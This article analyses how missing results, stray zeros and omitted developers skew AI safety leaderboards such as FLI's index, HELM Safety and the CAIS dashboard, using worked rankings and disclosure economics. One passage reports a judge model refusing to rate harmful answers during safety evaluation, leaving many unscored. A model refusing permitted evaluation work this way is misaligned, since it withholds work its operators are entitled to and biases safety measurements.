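# Models marked "not evaluated" in AI safety leaderboards: how missing results bias comparisons between labs

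## What a missing result in a safety leaderboard is

A safety leaderboard is a public table that ranks or grades AI models, or the companies that develop them, on safety. Stanford University, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) each publish one. Such tables often have missing entries, which are places where a result should appear but does not, however they are labeled. A missing entry makes developers harder to compare than the table's layout suggests.

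The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared eight AI developers in the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Part of its evidence was a table of scores from HELM Safety, a set of five tests run by researchers at Stanford. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Six developers have an average score: 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.97 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.91 each for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 0.87 for DeepSeek's R1 and 0.84 for xAI's Grok-4. For the other two, GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai and Qwen3-Max from Alibaba, the table has only "Model not evaluated".

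Most of the spread in the six models' averages comes from one test, HarmBench, which measures how well a model resists jailbreaks (prompts built to get round its safeguards). HarmBench scores range from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5, while on each of the other four tests the best and worst of the six models are at most 0.08 apart. The missing results for GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max therefore mainly leave open how well they would have resisted jailbreaks. The label also doesn't show who failed to evaluate them. It appears under the developer's name, although Stanford runs the tests. Both models could be tested, since the same appendix gives their scores on two other collections of safety tests, TrustLLM and the CAIS benchmarks.

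### Who fills in the table

What a missing result can mean depends largely on who was supposed to produce it. In some scorecards, one evaluator runs every test on every model. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues did this in *HELM Safety* (2024), running five tests on 24 models under the same conditions, and the CAIS dashboard does it with six tests. The developer does not choose the tests, and an empty cell usually means that the evaluator did not or could not run something. Running everything takes money and computing time. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues described HELM, the broader Stanford project from which HELM Safety takes its name. They reported 4,939 runs on 30 models, which cost $38,001 for commercial access and used about 19,500 GPU hours.

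A compiled scorecard, which sets developers' published results for their own models side by side, is cheaper to produce. The developer picks the tests, so an empty cell may reflect a developer's choice. Each developer also picks the test conditions, so two filled cells may not be comparable. Liang and colleagues point out that details of the prompting can swing the same model's accuracy on the same task from 30% to 80%.

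The Future of Life Institute (FLI) index belongs to a third type, in which experts grade companies on a file of evidence. For the winter edition, FLI staff assembled evidence on 35 indicators in six domains, including Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Current Harms. Eight experts then gave each company a letter grade from A+ to F in each domain they were competent to judge. FLI set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each expert decided how much weight to give the HELM Safety table relative to, say, a company's privacy policy. FLI converted the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades in each domain where at least three had given one, and averaged the six domain scores into an overall grade.

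The discretion is used in practice. OpenAI averaged higher than Google DeepMind on both Stanford benchmarks in the file but scored lower in Current Harms, 1.77 against 2.10.

A panellist who sees "Model not evaluated" under Z.ai could skip the indicator, mark the company down, or guess from the other benchmarks. FLI's grading method has a rule for absent panellists (a minimum of three) but none for absent scores, and because FLI keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot find out what the panel did. The grading scale for Current Harms runs from an A for no meaningful safety failures to an F for widespread ones, with no grade for "unknown". In Risk Assessment, the domain that covers a developer's own testing, an F expressly includes "No credible assessment". The panel can therefore grade a company on its failure to publish a risk assessment, but the Current Harms scale has no equivalent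 provision for a company that Stanford has not tested.

A missing HELM Safety result can have only a small effect on a company's overall score, but the gaps between some companies are also small. HELM Safety is one of seven indicators in Current Harms, which makes up a sixth of the overall grade. If the panel's average for one company in that domain moved by 0.3, about the distance from a D to a D+, the company's overall score would move by 0.05. Z.ai scored 1.12 overall and Meta 1.10, while DeepSeek scored 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98. A 0.05 change in one company's score could reverse the order of either pair.

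### Cells, rows and labels

A missing cell occurs when a model is in the table but lacks a score on one or more of the tests. A missing row occurs when a model or developer is absent from the table or is listed without any scores. (FLI prints developers as columns, but the distinction is the same.) Whether an absence is a missing cell or a missing row can depend on how many benchmarks the table covers. GLM-4.6 is a missing row in the HELM Safety table, but if the four benchmarks in FLI's evidence are combined into one table, it has results from two of them and a missing cell under HELM Safety.

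A missing row is harder to notice than a blank cell, because a developer who is left out altogether leaves no gap in the table. The French company Mistral was not in the Winter 2025 index, for which FLI chose companies mainly from the top ten of a popularity ranking of models. FLI added Mistral to the next edition, where it got the lowest overall score of nine companies, so readers who had treated its earlier absence as neutral would have overrated it. In HELM, by contrast, Liang and colleagues could not include some closed models, such as Google's PaLM, which they expected to be quite accurate. They warned that their comparison of open and closed models reflected only the models they had. Kaiyom and colleagues mention the reverse case, in which the UK AI Safety Institute published results for five language models without identifying them.

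Labels for these gaps follow no convention. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, uses "Not available" for Meta's Muse Spark in all four of its benchmark tables. The previous edition used "Model not evaluated" for Z.ai and Alibaba. The change of wording may mean that someone tried and could not get access, or it may mean nothing. Only one cell in the July edition's CAIS table has "N/A", which can stand for "not available" or "not applicable". It is for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview on a test of AI agents under attack. The summary page also uses "N/A" for Mistral, which had no earlier grade, in the row that compares each company's grade with its last one.

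A zero is worse than any of these labels, because it looks like a measurement. In the HELM Safety table of the 2026 edition, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro has 0.00 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, but its average over the five tests is listed as 0.87. That is the mean of its other four scores (0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.75). Including the zero would give 0.70, so whoever computed the average seems to have treated the BBQ result as missing. A true score of zero would also be strange, because each BBQ question has three possible answers, one of them "I don't know", and random guessing should get about a third right. A failed run, or answers in a format that the automatic scoring could not match, are more likely explanations, though unmatched answers might count as a real zero under the test's rules.

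The detailed data behind a leaderboard can contain the information needed to avoid this confusion. AIMS's *BBQ*, a page where a Stanford group publishes answer-by-answer results from HELM Safety for 81 models, has separate legend entries for "Incorrect (0)" and "Unobserved". A summary table that gives one number per model can lose that distinction.

A real score can hide a missing result, for example when the score belongs to an outdated model. FLI closed its evidence for the winter index on 8 November 2025 and published in December. FLI notes that the index did not cover Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Four of the six developers with a HELM Safety average had therefore released newer models for which the table had no results.

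The other way is to use the score of an older or smaller model in place of the untested flagship's. The winter index includes a second Stanford benchmark, AIR-Bench, which gives a model 5,694 prompts across 314 risk categories and measures how often it refuses when it should. The Future of Life Institute's table for AIR-Bench has no blanks, but the scores for Z.ai and Alibaba come from different models than the flagships named in the HELM Safety table.

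| Developer | Model in the HELM Safety table | Average | Model in the AIR-Bench table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.98 | GPT-5 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0.87 | R1 | 0.48 |
| xAI | Grok-4 | 0.84 | Grok-4 | 0.40 |
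| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | Model not evaluated | GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Model not evaluated | Qwen3 235B | 0.79 |

FLI prints the models' names, so it isn't concealing this. But a reader who goes by the company names at the top will conclude that Alibaba came third of eight, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. That position is based on a model from a family that FLI classes as "non-frontier" a few pages later. Both tables use the HELM release of 2 October 2025, and FLI retrieved both on the same day in November. Yet FLI left the same two developers blank in one table and used stand-in models for them in the other, without stating a reason for the difference.

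Results from Kaiyom and colleagues suggest that a sibling model's score can be either too high or too low as a substitute for a missing one. On HarmBench, where higher scores are safer, Meta's Llama 3 scored 0.727 with 8 billion parameters and 0.640 with 70 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini also beat the full GPT-4o, 0.849 to 0.829. But Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913, below the newer, larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.981. These are 2024 models on one test, and the gaps between siblings may well have changed since. Even so, there is no general rule for adjusting Alibaba's 0.79 up or down to estimate a score for Qwen3-Max.

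### How researchers began to count the gaps

HELM was the first large attempt to measure the problem of missing results in capability tests. Before running any tests, Liang and colleagues went through the published evaluations of more than 40 language models and recorded which datasets each had been tested on. They found 405 datasets in use, with very little overlap between models. The papers that introduced two major models of the time, Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic, had no datasets in common. For several other models, including one from the Russian company Yandex, the team knew of no public results.

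They then chose 16 core scenarios, each a task in a given domain and language, such as answering questions about news articles. The average model had already been tested on 17.9% of them, or about three. That count was generous because it included any later work by anyone, under any conditions. After the team's own runs, the share was 96.0%, and they attributed the remaining 4.0% to technical issues with specific models.

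"Coverage" is the proportion of model-and-test pairs in a table that have a result. It depends on which models and tests are counted. HELM's 96.0% counts only the 30 models in the study, so the absence of PaLM does not reduce it. The same paper also gives a different coverage figure, 87.5%, which is the share of the 112 combinations of a core scenario and a type of measurement (accuracy, fairness, toxicity and so on) that the team could measure at all.

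Safety testing was even patchier. When Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety in November 2024, they cited a survey of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Alongside their own results, they published a grid of 24 models by five tests to show what had been publicly known before. A full circle marked a full evaluation, a half-filled circle meant that only a previous version of the model had been tested, and an empty circle meant no evaluation.

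The half-filled circle is useful because it marks when a result comes from an outdated model, whereas most tables would print the old score without comment. But the grid relies on reports from developers and benchmark creators, so an empty circle can mean either that a developer never ran the test or that it ran the test privately and didn't share the result.

HELM Safety filled all 120 cells in its table. Within a year, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max had been released and results were missing again. Each round of releases requires new evaluations to keep coverage complete, and a table that was complete at launch can be mostly out of date two editions later.

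### Three processes behind a gap

Whether a missing result distorts a comparison depends on why it is missing. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Rubin asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes data to go missing. His work led to the standard classification of missing data into three types, which Stef van Buuren explains in the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. Every entry has some probability of being missing, and the types differ in what that probability depends on.

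If every entry is equally likely to be missing, the data are missing completely at random. For example, a power cut might wipe out whichever test runs were in progress. The remaining scores would still be a fair sample of all the scores. The 4.0% of entries that HELM could not fill come fairly close to this, but the technical issues affected specific models, so some models were more likely to have gaps than others.

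The next type is called "missing at random", a name that suggests more randomness than it requires. The probability of a gap can differ between entries, as long as it depends only on things the analyst can see. Kaiyom and colleagues chose their 24 models by performance on popular capability benchmarks, so weaker models were less likely to get a row. If nothing else affected the choice, untested models would be neither safer nor less safe than tested models of equal capability. The table's average would describe capable models rather than models in general, but analysts could still fairly compare equally capable models, because the capability scores are public.

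In the last type, "missing not at random", the probability of a gap depends on the missing score itself, even after accounting for all the observed data. Such a gap is called informative. A developer creates one by running a test, disliking the result and leaving it out, but informative gaps can also arise without bad faith, as HELM Safety shows. Four of its five tests need a judge, a language model that reads each answer and rates how harmful it is. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, it often refused to rate harmful answers. In one of the worst cases, the model DBRX's answers on the HarmBench test, it gave usable ratings to only 72.8% of them. The unrated answers would have been disproportionately harmful, so an average over the rest would have made DBRX look safer than it was. The team instead used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges, which rated all or nearly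 all of the same answers.

In symbols, let M stand for the pattern of gaps, and split the scores into those observed and those missing:

- Missing completely at random: P(M | observed, missing) = P(M)
- Missing at random: P(M | observed, missing) = P(M | observed)
- Missing not at random: P(M | observed, missing) still varies with the missing scores

The table alone isn't enough to tell the second line from the third, because that would require the missing scores. To classify the blanks under GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, we would need to know how Stanford chose the models for its October 2025 release. Newness alone probably doesn't explain them, since that release included a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated three days earlier.

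## How one missing score changes a ranking

Even when a table does not show why a score is missing, readers can often work out how much the gap matters. The CAIS results in the July 2026 index are a convenient example because one model lacks one score, another has none, and the other seven have all of them. The Future of Life Institute took these results from the CAIS dashboard on 15 May 2026.

CAIS runs six tests on each model and averages the results into a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, CAIS claims that the dashboard allows "apples-to-apples comparisons". The tests cover quite different kinds of behavior:

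- Agent Red Teaming measures how well AI agents withstand malicious users and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material that an agent reads. The attacks include attempts to make the agent leak confidential information.
- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of expert-level virology questions that specialists judged too hazardous to answer. FLI describes the result as a refusal rate, but since lower is better in this table, the printed figure is presumably the share of questions that the model did not refuse.
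- The miscalibration score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on 2,500 academic questions written by experts. A model that gives wrong answers with great confidence scores badly.
- MASK tests whether a model will lie under pressure, which is different from whether its beliefs are correct.
- Machiavelli puts the model in 30 text-based games. CAIS uses the part of the results that measures deception.
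- TextQuests Harm measures how readily a model takes wantonly harmful actions in text adventure games.

The full results are below, with the models in order of their published average.

| Model | Agent Red Teaming | VCT refusal | HLE miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests Harm | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 44.50 | 42.30 | 28.10 | 17.10 | 56.00 | 20.80 | 34.80 |
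| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41.50 | 84.00 | 41.90 | 9.90 | 52.00 | 24.40 | 42.30 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 90.10 | 43.90 | 42.50 | 48.30 | 53.70 | 3.90 | 47.10 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 75.80 | 98.40 | 58.50 | 15.80 | 56.60 | 22.00 | 54.50 |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview (Alibaba) | N/A | 99.50 | 66.30 | 38.50 | 60.10 | 17.20 | 56.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 68.00 | 99.50 | 50.30 | 53.80 | 55.70 | 18.80 | 57.70 |
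| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 90.90 | 100.00 | 57.10 | 32.60 | 54.60 | 26.20 | 60.20 |
| Mistral-large-2512 (Mistral) | 90.91 | 100.00 | 80.50 | 58.60 | 66.10 | 19.50 | 69.27 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | | | | | | Not available |

Seven of the eight published averages match the mean of the model's six scores. Qwen has only five scores, and its published average of 56.32 is their total, 281.6, divided by five. FLI doesn't explain the "N/A". The averages for Qwen and Mistral have a meaningful second decimal, while the others look rounded to one decimal with a zero added. This is a small clue that someone may have tested or averaged these two models separately.

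### The missing cell that lifts Qwen to fifth

Qwen ranks fifth of the eight models by published average, ahead of Gemini, which averages 57.70. But Gemini's average includes a score of 68.00 on Agent Red Teaming, which Qwen has no score for. A fair comparison can use only the five tests that all eight models took. The five-test averages below are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Published average | Rank | Five-test average (arithmetic) | Rank |
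|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.80 | 1 | 32.86 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.30 | 2 | 42.44 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.10 | 3 | 38.46 | 2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.50 | 4 | 50.26 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | 56.32 | 5 | 56.32 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.70 | 6 | 55.62 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.20 | 7 | 54.10 | 5 |
| Mistral-large-2512 | 69.27 | 8 | 64.94 | 8 |

Without Agent Red Teaming, Qwen drops to seventh. Its own average stays the same because it has no score on that test, but Gemini's and DeepSeek's averages improve enough to move them ahead of it. Most models do badly on Agent Red Teaming. The seven models that took it average 71.67 on it and 48.38 on the other five tests, calculated from the same figures. Including it worsens the average of every model that took it except GPT-5.5, which improves by less than 0.2. DeepSeek's average worsens by about 6 points and Grok's by almost 9.

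Averaging over the available tests is equivalent to guessing that the model would have scored its own average on any test it missed. Suppose a table has n tests and a model took k of them, with an average of m. Filling each of the n − k gaps with m gives a total of km + (n − k)m = nm, and dividing by n gives m again. For Qwen, putting 56.32 into the empty cell raises the total to 337.92, and dividing by six gives 56.32.

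Qwen's fifth place depends on treating it as though it had scored 56.32 on Agent Red Teaming. That would be the third-best result on the test, behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and well ahead of Gemini. The table includes real Agent Red Teaming scores for the other seven models, which allows a rough check on this kind of guess. Predicting each model's score from its average on the other five tests gives an average error of 23.6 points (arithmetic on the published figures), and the predictions are too favorable for six of the seven models. The largest error is for Grok, which has a predicted score of 38.46 and a real score of 90.10.

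Qwen might still have done well. In FLI's HELM Safety table, where higher is safer, it scored 0.99 on HarmBench, tied with GPT-5.5 for the highest score. The models with the lowest HarmBench scores, DeepSeek and Mistral, were also among the worst on Agent Red Teaming. But Grok scored 0.91 on HarmBench and a poor 90.10 on Agent Red Teaming, so a model that resists jailbreaks in HarmBench may not resist attacks on agents. Qwen's general capabilities wouldn't predict its result well either, since FLI notes that the CAIS tests have a low correlation with general capabilities.

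Qwen would keep its lead over Gemini with any Agent Red Teaming score below 64.5, because Gemini's six scores add up to 346.1 and Qwen's five add up to 281.6. Only two of the seven tested models scored that low.

Gemini and Qwen are only 0.7 points apart on average across the five common tests, because much larger differences mostly cancel out. Gemini is 16 points better on miscalibration and 4.4 better on Machiavelli, while Qwen is 15.3 better on MASK and 1.6 better on TextQuests Harm, and they tie on virology. The table has no margins of error, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be noise and doesn't show that Gemini is safer than Qwen. The common-test average does show that Qwen's published lead comes entirely from the test it wasn't evaluated on.

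### A gap can also push a model down

Qwen was lucky to be missing a score on a test where most scores are high, since high scores are bad here. Dropping one of six scores changes a model's average by a fifth of the difference between the six-score average and the dropped score. The omission helps a model if it would have done worse on that test than its own average, and hurts it if it would have done better.

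To test the effect of a missing score, we can delete existing ones. The seven fully tested models have 42 scores in total. If each score is deleted in turn and the model's average is recalculated from its remaining five, with every other published average unchanged, the model's rank changes in 12 of the 42 cases. The rank changes below are also calculated from the published figures.

| Test left blank | Changes in the affected model's rank |
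|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Grok 3rd to 2nd, Gemini 6th to 5th, DeepSeek 7th to 4th |
| VCT refusal | GPT-5.5 2nd to 1st, GLM 4th to 3rd, Gemini 6th to 4th, DeepSeek 7th to 4th |
| HLE miscalibration | None |
| MASK | GPT-5.5 2nd to 3rd, GLM 4th to 7th |
| Machiavelli | None |
| TextQuests Harm | Grok 3rd to 4th, GLM 4th to 7th, Gemini 6th to 7th |

When a missing score changes a model's rank, the model moves up if the gap is in Agent Red Teaming or the virology test and down if it is in MASK or TextQuests Harm. Without its virology score, GPT-5.5 would average 33.94 and take first place from Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini could rank anywhere from fourth to seventh with the same behavior, depending on which score was missing. A missing Machiavelli score never changes the ranking, since most scores on that test are in the fifties, close to many of the models' overall averages.

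Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral keep their places whichever score is missing because their averages are far enough from their neighbors'. The distance between averages therefore helps a reader judge whether a missing score could change the ranking. One missing score out of six will rarely reverse two models that are 15 points apart, but it can easily reverse two that are one or two points apart, as Qwen and Gemini are.

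Instead of averaging only the available tests, scorecard publishers could fill an empty cell with the worst possible score or an estimate based on other models' results. They could also leave it empty and give the model's best and worst possible ranks. Each of these options also involves an assumption or a loss of precision, but readers are more likely to notice it than the assumption behind 56.32 in a column of averages.

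### A zero that may be a missing score

Qwen's missing score is labeled as missing. FLI's HELM Safety table lists Gemini 3.1 Pro's BBQ score as 0.00, which looks like a result, but the published average leaves it out. Gemini's position changes a lot depending on whether the zero is treated as a result or a missing score.

The published average leaves out Gemini's zero on BBQ, which places Gemini joint fourth of eight with Grok 4.3. Counting the zero lowers its average to 0.70 (calculated from the published figures) and moves it to seventh, behind GLM 5.1 at 0.81 and DeepSeek at 0.80 and ahead of only Mistral at 0.67. If all eight models are compared on just the other four tests, Gemini is sixth with 0.873, because Grok rises to 0.935 and DeepSeek to 0.885. GLM falls to last place with 0.765, because it loses its perfect BBQ score and did poorly on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses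 harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

A real zero would be remarkable, because a model would have to recognize the right answers and avoid them to score that low. AIMS reports that HELM Safety gave models no worked examples, had them choose from fixed answers, and ran them at temperature 0, which makes output as predictable as possible. The AIMS data cover 999 questions. If Gemini answered the same number, a score that rounds to 0.00 means it got at most four right, whereas random guessing would get about 333. Even a model that always chose "I don't know" should get around half, because BBQ asks each question once with too little context to answer it and once with enough.

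Google's earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.96 on BBQ in the winter edition's version of the table, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). All six scored models got at least 0.93. A fall from 0.96 to nothing points to a fault in the testing, though a new model can be worse than its predecessor.

One possible fault is in how the software reads answers. Kaiyom and colleagues score BBQ by exact match, so a correct answer in an unexpected format can count as wrong. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025), in *HELM Capabilities*, describe a similar failure on another Stanford leaderboard. They asked models to end with a sentence in a set format, but some models put the answer letter in bold or wrapped the sentence in mathematical formatting. The official rule for extracting answers missed these variants, so the team rewrote it. If Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every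 BBQ question in a format the scoring rule didn't recognize, it could score zero even if all its answers were correct.

Another possibility is that Gemini returned nothing. *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes Gemini 3 Pro returning empty text for certain files without any error message. The developer who started the thread later suggested that, with the temperature at 0, the model's hidden reasoning may have used up the whole output limit. That is one user's guess about an older version of Gemini, and the problem would have to occur on nearly every question to explain the BBQ score. If it did, Gemini's other HELM Safety results would also be in doubt, because a judge could rate an empty reply to a dangerous request as harmless.

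A failed run is still only an inferred explanation for the zero, because FLI's table has no note about it and the HELM team doesn't seem to have explained it publicly. The published average fits that explanation. Kaiyom and colleagues define the HELM Safety average as the mean of all the benchmark scores, so a real zero would have been included.

Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also well below what guessing would give, but it counts toward Mistral's average, which makes the treatment of Gemini harder to defend. Without that score, Mistral's average would be about 0.81 instead of 0.67 (calculated from the published figures), roughly level with DeepSeek and GLM. The same kind of fault may have affected Gemini completely and Mistral partly. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also score 0.63 and 0.49 on BBQ, while their predecessors scored 0.94 and 0.97 in the winter edition. These might be real declines,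 since a model that always answered "I don't know" would get about 0.49. But if formatting is to blame, leaving out only the exact zero corrects the most obvious error and still lets less obvious ones affect the averages.

Stanford is unlikely to settle the question. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, the day after FLI retrieved its scores, according to the *Maintenance Mode Policy* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Volunteers now maintain the software and will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. The code remains public, so others could repeat the BBQ run for as long as Google offers the model. The answers themselves would probably be enough, since a few minutes' reading should show whether they are wrong, blank or just in the wrong format.

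### How a missing row can reverse two other models

Under some ranking methods, omitting a model's entire row can change the order of the remaining models, even though a model with no scores cannot get a misleading average itself.

Earlier HELM leaderboards ranked models by mean win rate. A model's win rate is how often it scores better than another model when compared with every other model on every test, with a tie counting as half a win. In voting theory this is essentially a Borda count, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates. The CAIS table has eight models and five common tests, so each model is compared with seven others on five tests, for a total of 35 comparisons. Leaving out one model reduces that to 30. The win counts below were calculated from the published figures.

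| Model | Wins of 35, all eight models | Wins of 30, without Claude Opus 4.7 | Wins of 30, without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 24 | 22 |
| Grok 4.3 | 26 | 24 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25 | | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.5 | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | 13.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.5 | 11.5 | 9 |
| Mistral-large-2512 | 4.5 | 3.5 | |

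With all eight models in the table, Gemini is ahead of GLM by 16.5 wins to 16. Without Claude Opus 4.7, GLM leads by 15 to 14.5, although neither model's scores have changed. Gemini beat Claude on two tests, Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm, while GLM beat it only on MASK, so removing Claude takes away two of Gemini's wins and one of GLM's.

Removing a weak model can also change the ranking. Mistral is last on almost any measure, but Gemini beat it on all five tests, while GLM beat it on four and lost to it on TextQuests Harm. Without Mistral, GLM is again ahead of Gemini, by 12 to 11.5, and DeepSeek overtakes Qwen. If FLI had ranked the models by win rate, adding Mistral to this edition would have reversed the order of two pairs of models above it.

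Meta's Muse Spark, whose scores really are missing, could have had the same effect. Its scores would add five comparisons for each of the other models, and GLM would overtake Gemini if it won at least one more of them than Gemini did. For example, a Muse Spark score between 15.8 and 53.8 on MASK would give GLM a win and Gemini none. Four of the six other models have a MASK score in that range. Gemini could make up for this on the other tests, so we can't tell which of the two would rank higher.

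Small score differences also have too much influence on win rates. Gemini's win over Claude on Machiavelli, 55.7 against 56.0, counts as much as GLM's 38-point lead over Gemini on MASK. If Claude had won that comparison instead, Gemini would have 15.5 wins and GLM would lead with all eight models included. Xu and colleagues rank models on HELM Capabilities by mean score instead of win rate because a win rate depends on which models are compared and because minor score changes can invert ranks.

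Plain averages avoid the first problem because a model's average uses only its own scores. On the five common tests, Gemini has 55.62 and GLM 50.26 whether or not Claude, Mistral or Muse Spark is in the table. Adding Muse Spark could move one or both of them down a place, but it couldn't reverse their order. This holds as long as the scores are on a fixed scale. Rescaling each test so that the best model gets 0 and the worst gets 100 would again make every average depend on which models are included.

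The ranking also depends on which tests are compared, and a missing score can change that set. Agent Red Teaming is excluded from the common tests only because Qwen has no score on it. With Qwen in the comparison, there are five common tests, and Grok is ahead of GPT-5.5 by 38.46 to 42.44 (calculated from the published figures). Without Qwen, the remaining seven models have all six tests in common, and GPT-5.5 is ahead by 42.28 to 47.07. DeepSeek and Gemini also change places. Restricting the comparison to common tests treats Qwen and Gemini alike, but Qwen's missing score then removes Grok's worst result and moves Grok ahead of GPT-5.5.

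## The view that a missing result should count against the developer

Qwen's published average makes it look better than it should because the calculation skips the test that Qwen is missing. One alternative is to fill the empty cell with the worst possible score. One argument for this is that if an untested model leaks confidential data or helps someone plan an attack, most of the harm falls on users and the public, who had no say in whether anyone tested it. The developer, however, can usually arrange a test by giving evaluators access, paying for the run or doing the testing itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, mentions "safe harbors", which protect good-faith evaluators from account suspension and legal reprisal.

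Treating a missing result as neutral also rewards developers for withholding results. Most models' averages improve without Agent Red Teaming, so a developer who foresaw this would benefit from keeping evaluators from running that test. If a missing result counts as the worst possible score, withholding it can never help, because no real result could be worse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the related point that developers face no public pressure to deal with serious concerns if the findings of outside reviews stay secret.

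### Why silence can look like bad news

The theory behind this view comes from two economists who studied sellers that know more than their customers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both concluded that, under certain conditions, a seller can't profit by keeping quiet about a product's quality.

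Suppose five developers have run a safety test on which 100 is the safest score, and they scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Readers know these five scores but not which developer got which, and they know that every developer has its result. If nobody publishes, readers can only assume the average, 50, for each. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, the average of the unpublished scores falls to 30, so the developer with 50 gains by publishing too.

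| Scores of the silent developers | Their average | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

At the end, only the worst developer is silent, and readers can work out its score anyway.

Grossman shows that the argument works even with a single seller. In his example, a seller has a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but can be vague. If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty.

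Milgrom gives a short proof for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one, but not falsify it. Let θ be the product's quality, x the data and r(x) the salesman's report. Because he could always reveal everything, he gives a vaguer report only if the buyer's estimate of quality is at least as high as it would be with all the data:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x

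A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy will be right on average, so both sides have the same mean, E[θ]. If the left side is never larger and the means are equal, the two sides must be equal, and the salesman gains nothing by being vague. The buyer in this model assumes that the salesman conceals only unfavorable information, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

Real readers may be more trusting. In the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many recipients were not skeptical enough about this silence unless they got repeated feedback. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". Leaderboard publishers could do so by putting a bad score in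 the empty cell, so that readers don't have to infer one themselves.

### Where the argument fails for safety tests

The argument holds only if a result is easy to disclose and verify, and if everyone knows the developer has one. Safety tests only partly meet these conditions.

Explaining what a score means can take far more work than publishing it. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain his research on ulcers. If explaining or checking quality costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst product, and sellers can't offer a warranty instead, buyers will treat all sellers alike. Some safety findings are also too sensitive to publish in full. A developer with a good result on dangerous virology questions may have an honest reason to withhold the details.

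When developers test their own models, the results are hard to verify. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Results from public benchmarks run by Stanford or CAIS are easier to verify because other evaluators can repeat the tests.

The argument requires everyone to know that the developer has a result, and this is the condition that fails most clearly. Milgrom admits that in his model the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody can verify this for an AI company, so a company that disliked its result can claim it never ran the test.

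In a larger version of the example, there are ten developers, two at each of the five scores, and only one of each pair has run the test. The developers with results of 90, 70 and 50 publish. Of the seven who stay silent, five never ran the test and have true scores that average 50, and two are hiding scores of 30 and 10. The average true score of the seven is 41.4, so the developer with 30 does better by staying silent, and the process stops. A reader who assumed that every silent developer would score 10 would underestimate five of the seven, by 20 to 80 points.

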